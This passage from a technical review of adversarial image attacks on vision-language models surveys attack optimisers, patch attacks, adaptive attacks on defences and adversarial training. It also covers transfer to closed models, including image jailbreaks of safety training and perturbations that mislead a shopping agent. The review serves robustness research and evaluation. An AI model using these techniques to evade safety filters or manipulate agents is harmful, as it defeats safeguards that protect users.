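It replaces the sign step with the update rule of Adam, a standard optimiser for training networks. Adam keeps running averages of the gradient g (first-order momentum) and of its square (second-order momentum):

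mₖ = β₁·mₖ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)·gₖ, vₖ = β₂·vₖ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)·gₖ²

Adam keeps running averages of each pixel value's gradient (m) and squared gradient (v). It corrects both averages for starting at zero, then moves the value in proportion to m/√v. If the gradient keeps the same sign and size, the value moves by nearly the full learning rate at each step. If the gradient keeps changing sign, the value hardly moves, whereas a sign step would push it back and forth by the full amount.

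VMA also replaces hard clipping with a differentiable transformation. The search changes an unrestricted number z for each pixel value and computes the image as

x′ = lo + sigmoid(z)·(hi − lo), with lo = max(x − ε, 0) and hi = min(x + ε, 1)

The sigmoid function always lies between 0 and 1, so every z gives a permitted pixel value. Wang and colleagues tested the two changes separately on Phi-3:

| Sigmoid transformation | Momentum | Success | Average iterations |
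|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 71% | 104 |
| Yes | No | 79% | 71 |
| No | Yes | 88% | 45 |
| Yes | Yes | 96% | 26 |

The top row is the closest available stand-in for plain PGD, although the paper doesn't label it that way. If we treat it as PGD, VMA gains 25 percentage points and needs a quarter of the iterations, with momentum contributing more than the transformation. These results come from one model, and the Adam-based attack on Qwen2.5-VL described earlier beat PGD easily on one set of images but lost to it on another, so it is worth running both.

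The transformation's derivative shrinks near the limits of the budget, and at z = 5 it is about 38 times smaller than at z = 0. For a completely black pixel value, x equals lo, so starting from the original image would require z to be minus infinity. The code therefore has to start slightly inside the limit. The printed algorithm also subtracts the gradient of the target's probability, which would make the target less likely. An implementation should instead add that gradient or subtract the gradient of a loss.

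### Patches

Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign, or buys an advertisement that appears in an AI agent's screenshot, controls only part of the picture but can change that part completely. A patch attack models this with a mask M, which is 1 where the tester controls the pixels and 0 elsewhere. For patch contents p,

x′ = (1 − M)·x + M·p, ∇ₚL = M·∇ₓ′L

with all products taken pixel by pixel. The tester computes the usual image gradient and sets it to zero outside the patch. Inside it, the only limits are black and white.

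A 50 × 50 patch covers 5% of a 224 × 224 image, or 7,500 values. If the patch starts grey, each value can change by about 0.5. With the mean gradient of 0.001 from the FGSM example, the linear estimate for the change in loss is 3.75, not far below the 4.7 from changing every value in the image by 8/255. The estimate is very rough for such large changes, but it shows why a small patch can be enough for an attack.

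NVIDIA optimised a patch on a white square in the traffic-light picture and calls the results brittle, since they depend on placement, lighting, camera noise and shadows. It considers the patch unlikely to work as a physical sticker because the position has to be exact to the pixel. The encoder's patch grid probably contributes to this sensitivity, because moving the sticker a few pixels changes the contents of every 14-pixel square it covers.

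NVIDIA suggests using expectation over transformation (EOT) to make patches more robust, by applying random shifts, rotations, brightness changes and noise during the search. It doesn't report success rates with or without these changes. To draw conclusions about a physical sticker, a tester should measure success at positions and in lighting that the search didn't use. For an advertisement at a fixed place on a screen, it may be realistic to assume exact placement.

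### Warning signs of gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when harmful perturbations exist but gradients do not help an attacker find them. The loss may be flat around the image, or so jagged that its slope at one point does not predict its value a small step away. More steps and restarts may not help, because every step relies on the same uninformative gradients.

Athalye and colleagues list results that should make a tester suspicious. A one-step attack should not beat an iterative one with the same budget, since a well-tuned iterative attack can reach any image that a single step can. If FGSM does more damage than PGD, the tester should suspect PGD's settings or the gradients.

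A black-box attack should not beat a white-box one, because an attacker with the weights can always ignore them and run the black-box attack. For the same reason, random search should not find failures that a gradient attack missed. In Mei and colleagues' results for LLaVA with the FARE encoder, images computed on another encoder did more damage than the direct attack, which is a similar sign that the direct attack was too weak.

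The attack should also succeed almost every time when the perturbation budget is large. At ε = 128/255, an attacker can turn any photograph into a uniform grey square, which contains no information about the original image. If accuracy levels off well above chance as the budget grows, the attack is failing for a reason other than the model's robustness.

A VLM can answer many yes-or-no questions correctly without using the image, so the tester can measure chance accuracy by asking the same questions about a grey image. A strong attack should push accuracy below that baseline, because it can make the model respond as if the image contained something that isn't there.

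A test can show none of these signs and still miss harmful perturbations, because FGSM, PGD and a black-box search might all be poorly suited to the same model.

### Numerical causes

Sometimes an attack fails because the arithmetic is too imprecise. NVIDIA's traffic-light test runs PaliGemma 2 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only eight significant binary digits. Between 8 and 16, this format can store only multiples of 1/16, so a perturbation that changes a logit in that range by 0.02 may leave the measured loss unchanged. This is a particular problem for APGD, which sets its step size by counting how often the loss rises.

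Bfloat16 is also too coarse for pixel values. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring values are 1/256 apart, or about one brightness level. If the code stores the image in bfloat16 and takes steps of a quarter of a level, each step rounds back to the old value and the brighter pixels never change. Keeping the image and the perturbation in 32-bit precision, and converting only the copy that goes into the model, prevents this.

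The other numerical cause is that the cross-entropy loss saturates when the model is very confident. In float16, its gradient can round to exactly zero once the right answer's logit exceeds all others by about 20. Switching to the logit margin or DLR loss usually fixes this, and if the attack then starts working, the original loss was the reason it failed.

### Closed-loop prompting

An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence. It may use BPDA for steps without a derivative and EOT for random ones. Three defences from 2026 were tested with adaptive attacks by their designers, with very different results.

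Liu and colleagues defend CLIP, which they count as a VLM although it doesn't generate text. They add two small networks between its frozen encoders. One turns the class names' embeddings into extra inputs for the image encoder, and the other uses the resulting image features to adjust the class descriptions. The system does this for 32 randomly altered copies of each image and combines the results, giving more weight to those that agree.

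Liu and colleagues argue that gradients flow through every part. The encoders and added networks are differentiable. Selecting the most similar copies is a discrete step, but treating the selection as fixed gives the right gradient except exactly where the selection changes. The argument is sound, but it shows only that a gradient exists, and a gradient from one random set of copies may be a poor guide to the next set.

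They did run an adaptive attack with EOT. These are their results on DTD, a set of texture photographs, for the version trained on 16 examples per class:

| Attack | Budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62.9% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 1/255 | 57.6% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 4/255 | 47.3% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 8 restarts | 1/255 | 37.8% |
| EOT, 1 draw per step | 1/255 | 22.9% |
| EOT, 4 draws per step | 1/255 | 19.3% |

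The headline figure of 57.6% is about three times the 19.3% accuracy under the adaptive attack at a budget of 1/255. Any change within 1/255 is also within 4/255, so true accuracy at 4/255 can be no higher than 19.3%. Accuracy under the plain attack was 47.3% at that budget, so the plain attack missed at least 28 percentage points of failures.

EOT with one draw per step is PGD with new random copies at each step, so averaging doesn't explain the drop from 57.6% to 22.9%. The plain attack may have optimised against one fixed set of copies or left out part of the pipeline, but Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference. Some of the effect of restarts may also come from giving a random system eight chances to make a mistake.

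Much of the defence's score under plain PGD comes from the random copies. At 4/255, it scored 10.3% with one copy and 47.2% with four. Plain PGD works poorly against the randomness, so these scores don't show how much protection the copies give.

The stronger attack also changes how the models compare. Under plain PGD, the 16-example version looks more robust than the one trained only on ImageNet. Under EOT with four draws, it is less robust, scoring 19.3% against 28.7% on DTD. It leads R-TPT, an earlier defence, by only 2 points there. The ImageNet version leads R-TPT by 16 points, so the method probably provides some robustness. But the paper's claim that its gains aren't an artefact of gradient obfuscation is too strong for the main results.

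### PDA

PDA changes the question and leaves the image unchanged. A separate language model writes five paraphrases and splits each into three simpler questions. The VLM answers all 15 questions, the language model combines the answers for each paraphrase, and a majority vote decides the result.

A gradient can't pass through the vote or a closed language model. The questions don't depend on the image, however, so an attacker can generate them in advance and average the VLM's loss over them. The adaptive tests in *PDA* average over paraphrases, over the simpler questions, or over both. The table shows accuracy for LLaVA-1.5-7B on ImageNet-D, a set of generated pictures of objects, and on VQA-v2:

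| Attack | ImageNet-D, no defence | ImageNet-D, PDA | VQA-v2, no defence | VQA-v2, PDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 2/255 | 25% | 57% | 45% | 75% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 17% | 54% | 39% | 72% |
| Average over paraphrases | 20% | 53% | 41% | 72% |
| Average over simpler questions | 23% | 55% | 40% | 70% |
| Average over both | 21% | 54% | 42% | 74% |

The adaptive attacks lowered PDA's accuracy by at most 4 points on ImageNet-D and 5 on VQA-v2. These small drops are weak evidence of robustness, because the results without a defence suggest that the attacks were weak. Averaging over paraphrases lowered the undefended model's ImageNet-D accuracy from 25% under ordinary PGD to 20%, even though that model has no random questions to average over. Ordinary PGD must therefore have missed those additional failures.

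Other work supports this. At 4/255, the undefended model scored 42% on VQA-v2 under the PGD attack in *PDA*. It scored 25.3% at the same budget under an attack using Mei and colleagues' text loss, although their clean score was also lower. Quadrupling the budget from 2/255 to 8/255 lowered PDA's score by only 3 points on each dataset, which is one of the warning signs above.

JPEG compression alone raised accuracy on the attacked ImageNet-D images from 25% to 51%, nearly as much as PDA did, so the perturbations were evidently fragile. A better adaptive test would attack LLaVA's own vision encoder, because a perturbation that destroys the visual information should work however PDA words the question. PDA may still help against weak or transferred attacks, but these results don't establish robustness to a capable white-box attacker.

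### Detection from response profiles

Vashagh and Razavi-Far try to detect adversarial images instead of making the model respond to them correctly. Their detector measures how well an image matches a fixed set of general text prompts in a CLIP-style model. It summarises the matches in 43 numbers, some of which measure how much the matches change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred. A small network then uses these numbers to label the image clean or adversarial.

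In the ordinary tests, the attacker tries to fool only CLIP's classification. An adaptive attacker has to fool the detector as well. One suitable loss is L − λD, where L is the classification loss, D is the detector's score and λ sets the balance between them. Maximising it pushes CLIP towards a mistake while making the image look clean to the detector.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far included detector-aware optimisation in a comparison with older detectors. The table gives ROC-AUC, the chance that the detector scores a random adversarial image above a random clean one. Guessing gives 50%. The CW attack trades off a logit margin against the size of the change, and Flow bends the image slightly instead of changing its colours. STL-10, like CIFAR-10, is a set of small photographs.

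| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, detector-aware | STL-10, ordinary | STL-10, detector-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 98.9% | 82.4% | 98.0% | 86.0% |
| CW | 99.6% | 78.6% | 98.2% | 81.4% |
| Flow | 99.9% | 76.9% | 99.5% | 84.1% |

The two tests used different protocols, so the attacker's knowledge may not explain the whole drop. In the detector-aware comparison, the detector still beat all four older ones, the best of which averaged 69.3% on CIFAR-10 and 75.2% on STL-10.

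If the scores of clean and adversarial images follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 82.4% catches only about 37% of adversarial images when it wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. The same assumption gives a detection rate of 93% for an ordinary PGD test on CIFAR-10, close to the 92.85% that Vashagh and Razavi-Far measured.

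## What white-box tests have measured

Papers on white-box tests of VLMs use several measures, and the same experiment can look mild or severe depending on the measure.

### Accuracy, success rates and caption scores

Robust accuracy is the share of test questions that a model answers correctly under attack. The accuracy drop is accuracy on clean images minus robust accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, but papers differ on which attempts they count.

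Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and an attack leaves 20 of those answers correct. Robust accuracy is 20%, and the drop is 60 percentage points. The attack success rate is 75% if the tester counts only the 80 questions the model originally got right. It is 80% if every wrong answer counts as a success, including the 20 the model got wrong without the attack. The targeted success rate could be far lower, because many of the new wrong answers may not be the one the tester chose.

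CIDEr, the usual score for captions, compares a caption's wording with reference captions and gives more weight to matches on rarer phrases. A correct caption with unusual wording can therefore lose points. The score isn't a percentage, and good models often score above 100 on COCO, so a fall from 115 to 57 doesn't mean that half the captions are wrong.

### One model, one budget, four results

The measured robustness of LLaVA-1.5 depends heavily on the test. Several groups have attacked it on VQAv2 questions with a budget of 4/255. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) used a short PGD run. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) used 100 steps of APGD against one correct answer per question.

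In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) ran several attacks in sequence and dropped each question once its score had fallen far enough. They started with 100-step APGD runs in 16-bit precision against several correct answers, then moved to 32-bit precision and finally added targeted attacks. The table also includes the text-loss result from Mei and colleagues.

| Study | Version of LLaVA-1.5 | Attack | Clean | 4/255 |
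|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | 13B | Short PGD run | 87.4% | 80.6% |
| Malik and colleagues | 7B | APGD, one correct answer | 75.5% | 28.4% |
| Mei and colleagues | 7B | Text loss | 74.5% | 25.3% |
| Schlarmann and colleagues | 7B | Sequence of attacks | 74.5% | 0.0% |

Both versions use the same type of CLIP encoder, so the larger language model is unlikely to explain the 80-point gap. Because each attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, the best estimate for the 7B version is the lowest figure, zero.

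Fox and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 42.8% for Llama 3.2 Vision on VQAv2, compared with the 75.2% that its developer, Meta, reports. They attribute the difference mainly to details such as prompt format and image preprocessing.

Testing on a sample of images adds sampling error. At an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin is about ±4 percentage points with 500 questions and about ±10 with 100. Schlarmann and colleagues used 500 images for each attacked score but all available images for the clean score, so the difference between the scores includes some sampling error.

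### Models that reason in hidden vectors

Chen and colleagues avoided many of these problems by testing the same attack on four related models: Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which writes its reasoning as text, and three hidden-reasoning models built from it, LVR, Monet and SkiLa. They used 100 to 150 questions from each of V\*, MMVP and MMStar.

The attack ran up to 50 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) to raise the probability of a chosen wrong answer, changing each pixel value by at most 4/255 and stopping once the model made a mistake. The control was 50 random perturbations per image, each moving every pixel value up or down by the full 4/255.

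| Questions | Model | Clean | Correct under all 50 random perturbations | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\* | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.00% | 29.00% | 8.67% |
| V\* | LVR | 72.00% | 64.00% | 0.33% |
| V\* | Monet | 70.00% | 61.00% | 3.33% |
| V\* | SkiLa | 73.00% | 64.00% | 6.33% |
| MMVP | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.67% | 54.00% | 10.89% |
| MMVP | LVR | 70.67% | 58.67% | 3.33% |
| MMVP | Monet | 68.67% | 60.00% | 3.78% |
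| MMVP | SkiLa | 68.67% | 47.33% | 1.78% |
| MMStar | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.00% | 30.00% | 18.33% |
| MMStar | LVR | 62.00% | 53.00% | 11.33% |
| MMStar | Monet | 59.00% | 51.00% | 8.67% |
| MMStar | SkiLa | 55.00% | 35.00% | 5.00% |

The random column makes noise look more harmful than it usually is, because it counts a correct answer as lost if any one of 50 draws makes it wrong. On average, a single random perturbation left 91.90% of Qwen's correct V\* answers intact, and 97.17% of LVR's. Qwen's failures must be concentrated in a minority of fragile questions, because 69% of its correct answers survived all 50 draws. If failures were independent from one draw to the next, only about 1.5% would have survived (0.919⁵⁰).

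Chen and colleagues also tried a search that used answer probabilities but no gradients. On MMVP, 50 queries lowered LVR's accuracy from about 71% to 57%, hardly more than random noise did, and 300 queries lowered it to 49%. PGD lowered it to 3.33% in at most 50 steps.

On all three question sets, the models with hidden reasoning lost a larger share of their correct answers than Qwen did. On V\*, LVR lost more than 99% and Qwen 79%. Chen and colleagues suggest that written reasoning lets a model reconsider a misleading first impression, while the hidden vectors do very little. The evidence that the hidden vectors do little is strong. Replacing LVR's with zeros left its clean V\* accuracy unchanged at 72.00%. SkiLa's vectors for clean and attacked MMVP images had an average cosine similarity of 0.978, about the same as the similarity between its vectors for two different questions.

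The comparison with Qwen is less convincing. The attack computes its loss at the end of the question, before any reasoning begins. That suits a model that has effectively chosen its answer by then, but Qwen still has to write out its reasoning. Qwen's accuracy on attacked MMStar images rose from 18% to 52%, close to the clean score of 56%, when it was also given the reasoning it had written for the clean images. Most of the drop on MMStar therefore came through the written reasoning, and a loss that targeted that text might have lowered accuracy further.

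Qwen's clean score on V\* is also oddly low. It is about 30 points below the scores of three models built from it, and not far above the roughly one-third that guessing would get on these multiple-choice questions. All four models received V\* images at the same reduced size, so image size doesn't explain the difference.

The paper gives a standard deviation of 0.58 points for Qwen's 8.67%, but this covers only the variation between three runs. Using a sample of 100 questions adds a margin of error of 5 to 6 points either way.

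### LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision

The test that left LLaVA-1.5-13B with 80.6% accuracy also covered Llama 3.2 Vision. Unlike LLaVA, Llama 3.2 Vision brings in image features through extra attention layers inside the language model. Fox and colleagues attacked both on 500 VQAv2 questions:

| Budget | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
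| 4/255 | 80.6% | 32.4% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

They conclude that Llama is more robust than LLaVA, because its accuracy never fell by more than 10.4 points, while LLaVA's fell by up to 36. But the ranking depends on the measure. At 4/255, Llama lost 24% of its correct answers and LLaVA only 8%, although at 128/255 Llama lost the smaller share.

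Neither ranking is reliable, because the attack was too weak. A budget of 255/255 lets an attacker replace the photograph with any picture, yet LLaVA still answered half the questions correctly. Llama's accuracy rose from 32.4% at 4/255 to 37.4% at 128/255. Part of that rise could be sampling error, but accuracy should have fallen substantially.

One likely cause is that the search took only 5 steps at the smallest budget and 30 at the largest. Another is the loss, which the paper writes as a function of the image and the question, without the answer. If the code included the question's tokens in the loss, part of each step went into making the question's wording less probable.

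The scoring was generous too. VQAv2 has ten human answers per question, and its usual measure gives full marks only if at least three of them match the model's. Fox and colleagues accepted a match with any one, or an answer contained in another, so "no" could count as a match for "snow".

A test by Meta suggests that a stronger attack would have done more damage. Meta built a safety filter, Llama Guard 3 Vision, on Llama 3.2 Vision. Fox and colleagues note that PGD at 8/255 raised the share of harmful content the filter misclassified from 21% to 70%.

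### A shopping agent

Paredes La Torre (2026), in *Adversarial attacks against Modern Vision-Language Models*, tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B as shopping agents. Each agent received screenshots of a mock online shop and a command such as "buy a sweater", then chose a product to click. The attacker could change one product picture by up to 16/255.

The study used three attacks. The Basic Iterative Method (BIM) is the repeated sign step of Kurakin and colleagues, and PGD here is the same attack with a random start. The third attack ignores the target model and pushes the picture's embedding away from the original in four CLIP encoders at once. Each result comes from 630 trials:

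| Attack | LLaVA, correct purchases | LLaVA, attack success | Qwen, correct purchases | Qwen, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | – | 98.3% | – |
| BIM | 47.4% | 52.6% | 93.5% | 6.5% |
| PGD | 46.2% | 53.8% | 92.3% | 7.7% |
| CLIP encoders | 33.1% | 66.9% | 84.5% | 15.5% |

These success rates are 100% minus the rate of correct purchases, so they include mistakes the agents would have made anyway. Relative to clean images, the three attacks reduced the number of correct purchases by 47%, 49% and 63% for LLaVA, and by 5%, 6% and 14% for Qwen.

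The paper defines success as making the agent buy the attacker's chosen product, but its figures include every wrong purchase. In one example, the perturbed picture shows a sweatshirt, and an agent told to buy pants picks a golf bag.

Much of the gap probably comes from the attacks, although Paredes La Torre attributes it to differences between the models. PGD had access to Qwen's own weights, yet the CLIP attack succeeded twice as often on Qwen, which suggests that PGD was too weak. The paper doesn't state the number of steps. With steps of 1/255, BIM needs at least 16 to reach the edge of the budget. The paper's recommendation to run adversarial tests before deployment is still sensible.

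The CLIP attack is also an unequal test of the two models. One of its four encoders is the version of CLIP that LLaVA-1.5 uses, so the attack is nearly white-box for LLaVA. Qwen has a different encoder, so the perturbation had to transfer to it.

Attacks in other tests have been more effective against Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Chen and colleagues reduced its accuracy on MMVP from 72.67% to 10.89% with a quarter of this budget. In *Attention Hijacking*, replacing PGD's update rule with Adam more than tripled the success rate on Qwen2.5-VL. Qwen may still be somewhat harder to attack than LLaVA, since plain PGD also did better against LLaVA in that study, but the shopping test is weak evidence that Qwen is safe.

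### Training an encoder against its own attacks

Developers can also use input gradients to make a model more robust through adversarial training, which implements the min-max expression of Mądry and colleagues. At each update, the developer runs a short PGD attack on every image in the batch (the inner step), then changes the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images (the outer step). With ten PGD steps per update, this takes roughly eleven times as much compute as ordinary training.

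TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues published in 2023, applies this to CLIP's image encoder. It uses the labels of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. With s for CLIP's image-text score, as before, and tₖ for the text "A photo of" followed by class k, Schlarmann and colleagues give the loss for an image of class y as

L_TeCoA = −log( exp(s(x, t_y)) / Σₖ exp(s(x, tₖ)) )

The inner attack makes the correct label less likely, and the weight update makes it more likely again.

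Schlarmann and colleagues identify two problems with using the resulting encoder in a VLM. The loss uses only ImageNet's classes, so training can distort the features for anything else. Cosine similarity also doesn't depend on a vector's length. Training could double the length of every embedding without changing the loss, but a language model trained on the original embeddings would then receive unfamiliar input.

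Their alternative, FARE, needs neither labels nor text. Let g₀ be the original encoder, which stays fixed, and g the copy in training. The loss for an image x is

L_FARE = max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖g(z) − g₀(x)‖²

The inner step is the untargeted embedding attack from earlier, and the outer step changes the weights to move the attacked embedding back toward the original. The unaltered image is one of the permitted values of z, so a low loss also keeps the embeddings of clean images close to their original values. A developer can put the new encoder into an existing VLM without retraining the rest.

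Schlarmann and colleagues prove that if training moves an image's embedding by a distance d, its cosine similarity with any text changes by at most 2d divided by the embedding's length. For an embedding of length 10 that moves by 0.5, the limit is 0.1. The guarantee is loose because a change of 0.1 can alter CLIP's choice of label.

FARE was trained for two passes through ImageNet, with ten PGD steps per update. Schlarmann and colleagues estimate that this took about 0.2% of the compute used for CLIP's original training. They then put several encoders into LLaVA-1.5-7B and ran their sequence of attacks at 4/255. The budget beside each encoder's name is the one it was trained with.

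| Encoder | COCO captions (CIDEr), clean | COCO, 4/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 98.4 | 30.3 | 66.9% | 21.8% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 23.0% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% |

FARE's clearest advantage is on clean images. Under attack, it does better on captions, but the two methods are about equal on VQAv2. Training with the larger budget makes both more robust but less accurate on clean images. Even the best encoder loses more than half its score under attack.

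Malik and colleagues ran 10,000 steps of APGD to make LLaVA with the FARE encoder produce a chosen caption. The model partly resisted at 4/255, but most attacks succeeded at 8/255. *Robust CLIP*, which introduced FARE, claims in its abstract that stealthy attacks on LLaVA's users are "no longer possible" with this encoder, but that holds at most for the attacks and budgets tested in the paper.

### Adversarial pretraining on web-scale data

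FARE starts from an encoder that is vulnerable to attacks and has to keep its features close to the original ones. Malik and colleagues argued in June 2026 that this requirement limits how robust the encoder can become. They instead studied encoders trained on adversarial images throughout pretraining, using very large image-caption datasets. The features of these encoders differ from CLIP's, so the researchers trained LLaVA's projector and fine-tuned its language model to work with them.

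Training a VLM around every candidate encoder would take a lot of compute, so the researchers first fitted a single linear layer to map each robust encoder's features to CLIP's. They then measured how well the result classified attacked images using CLIP's text embeddings. Encoders with adversarial pretraining on images and captions did much better than those with adversarial training on ImageNet alone.

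The main test used 500 images from each of two caption sets and four question sets, with a budget of 8/255. The stronger attack, APGD-Ensemble, resembles the sequence used by Schlarmann and colleagues, with several correct answers and higher precision for the cases that survive. The table gives average scores:

| LLaVA's vision encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, APGD | Captions, ensemble | Questions, clean | Questions, APGD | Questions, ensemble |
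|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 12.5% | 0% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 25.9% | 14.2% |
| ViT-B/16, adversarial training on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 20.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 19.1% | 10.1% |
| AdvXL-G, adversarial pretraining, then ImageNet | 85.7 | 56.3 | 34.4 | 45.8% | 27.6% | 22.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarial pretraining only | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 32.5% | 25.9% |

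Under the ensemble attack, AdvXLCLIP-L scored three times as high as FARE on captions and nearly twice as high on questions, and its scores on clean images were closer to CLIP's. It has the same architecture as the CLIP encoder in LLaVA, so its advantage doesn't come from size. A larger version, AdvXLCLIP-H, scored 122.7 on clean COCO images, slightly above CLIP's 121.3, and 57.2 under the ensemble attack. The drop in clean-image performance that usually comes with robustness can therefore be small, at least for captions.

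Measured robustness still depends heavily on the choice of attack. At the same budget, FARE's caption score is 39.0 under APGD and 13.0 under the ensemble, so testing with APGD alone would have given a score three times as high.

Malik and colleagues conclude that pretraining on images together with text is the critical factor, and that scale on images alone isn't enough. Their experiment doesn't separate the effect of captions from the effect of scale, because the ImageNet-only encoder is smaller, saw far less data and had no captions, and none of the encoders had web-scale adversarial training on images alone. The comparison with FARE has a similar weakness. Malik and colleagues describe FARE as a plug-in replacement for CLIP, and if they didn't retrain LLaVA around it, some of the gap may come from retraining LLaVA around the other encoders.

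The next experiment applied adversarial training to the whole VLM. For each image, three PGD steps at 4/255 raised the loss on the text answer, and training then updated the projector and the language model but not the encoder. With AdvXLCLIP-L, the caption score under the ensemble attack rose only from 41.6 to 43.5. Accuracy on questions rose from 25.9% to 30.2%, but fell by 2.5 points on clean images. Training the encoder as well made captions less robust, with a score of 35.1.

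The same procedure failed with ordinary CLIP. The clean caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and scores under the ensemble attack stayed near zero. This is probably because an attack on frozen CLIP destroys most of the information about the picture, so the language model learns to rely less on the image. Malik and colleagues conclude that adversarially training a VLM requires a robust encoder. That conclusion holds only when the encoder stays frozen, because TeCoA and FARE both started from ordinary CLIP and made it more robust by changing its weights.

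The robust models also produced much less toxic text when Malik and colleagues used images to attack their safety training, even though these models hadn't been trained to resist such attacks.

For developers who can't retrain the model, the paper tests adding random noise to each image before passing it to ordinary LLaVA. The noise raised scores under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models, even when the attacker averaged gradients over several noisy copies. The researchers say the gains don't extend to a fully adaptive white-box attacker, and they recommend noise only against attackers who don't know how the system processes its images.

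## Whether gradients from open models predict failures in closed ones

The developers of closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude don't release the weights, so nobody outside these companies can compute image gradients for those models. A tester can instead run a transfer test, which involves computing a perturbation on one or more open surrogate models, saving the altered image, sending the file unchanged to the closed model with an ordinary prompt, and scoring the reply. Finding the perturbation requires no queries to the closed model, whereas SPSA and other query-based gradient estimates can need thousands per image.

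If an attack transfers, that proves the closed model fails on that image. A failed transfer is only weak evidence of robustness, as is a failed white-box attack.

### Why a perturbation can carry over

Most transfer attacks use the targeted embedding loss described earlier, summed over several surrogate encoders f₁, …, f_K:

min over allowed δ of Σₖ D( fₖ(x + δ), fₖ(x_target) )

Here D is a distance, often one minus the cosine similarity. Transfer is easiest when the target model uses one of the surrogates as its encoder, as the earlier encoder attacks showed.

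Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *V-Attack*, tried to make models mistake one object in a photograph for another, such as a dog for a cat. They computed some images on the CLIP encoder that LLaVA-1.5 uses and others on three different CLIP encoders together. The table shows how far each model's captions moved from the original object (0) to the chosen one (1):

| Target model | LLaVA's own encoder as surrogate | Three other CLIP encoders |
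|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.554 | 0.504 |
| InternVL | 0.283 | 0.536 |
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.210 | 0.560 |
| GPT-4o | 0.445 | 0.668 |

The group of three surrogates worked better than the single one on every model except LLaVA. A likely reason is that each surrogate's gradient has a part that other models share and a part peculiar to that surrogate. Averaging keeps the shared part and partly cancels the peculiar parts. If the peculiar parts were independent, averaging over K surrogates would shrink them by a factor of √K. Three CLIP encoders trained in similar ways have many peculiarities in common, so the benefit is probably smaller. The choice of surrogate also matters, since Mei and colleagues got far better transfer from adversarially trained encoders than from ordinary CLIP.

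Random crops help for a related reason. A perturbation can depend on how the image lines up with one encoder's patch grid, and the closed model may use another grid or resize the image first. If the search crops and enlarges the image slightly differently at each step, only changes that work at many positions and scales build up. This is expectation over transformation applied to unknown preprocessing. According to the supplement to *V-Attack*, the score on InternVL was 0.464 when each crop kept at least 90% of the image and 0.536 when the minimum was 75%. Lowering the minimum to 10% reduced the score to 0.493, probably because small crops often miss the object.

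### Attacks on safety training hardly transfer

The largest negative result comes from Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. They studied more than 40 open VLMs, 18 of which they built themselves, and searched for images that would each make a model answer many different harmful requests it should refuse. Claude 3 Opus scored the answers.

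Schaeffer and colleagues attacked 30 VLMs one at a time. The white-box attack always succeeded, usually within 500 gradient steps, but the resulting images had little or no effect on any other model. This was true whether or not the two models had the same vision encoder, the same language model or similar safety training.

Using several surrogates didn't help either. Schaeffer and colleagues formed three groups of eight VLMs and computed one image for each group. Each image worked on all eight models in its group and on none outside it.

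They found two partial exceptions, both between nearly identical models:

- Four VLMs started from the same weights, and three of them had extra training data. An image computed on the fourth raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The score on the attacked model was about 87.5%.
- An image computed on a VLM after one pass through its training data still worked partly on later versions of the same model. The effect faded with further training. After three passes the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% or so without an attack.

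Larger groups did help when all the members closely resembled the target. With eight such surrogates, the attack worked almost as well on the target as on the surrogates. The one model that resisted had also started from the same weights, but its developers had trained the projector alone before training it together with the language model.

This is good evidence that transfer is hard for the attack Schaeffer and colleagues used. They don't claim that no transferable attack exists, and they say limited computing power kept them from trying more sophisticated attacks.

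### Attacks on what a picture seems to show

Several groups report high transfer rates for a different goal, which is to make a closed model describe a picture that isn't there. Three of these studies allowed changes of up to 16/255, twice the usual 8/255:

| Attack | Images | Measure of success | Results on closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-guided gradient refinement (TGGR) | 200 | GPT-4o rates the reply's similarity to the target caption above 0.3 | GPT-4o 96%, Gemini 2.0 86% |
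| MPCAttack | 1,000 | A language model rates the similarity to the target's description above 0.5 | GPT-5 88.0%, Gemini 2.0 78.9%, GPT-4o 78.4%, Claude 3.5 8.2% |
| V-Attack | 300 | GPT-4o scores each caption 0, 0.5 or 1, and the result is the average | GPT-4o 0.668, GPT-5 0.534, Gemini 2.5 0.453, Claude 4 0.263 |

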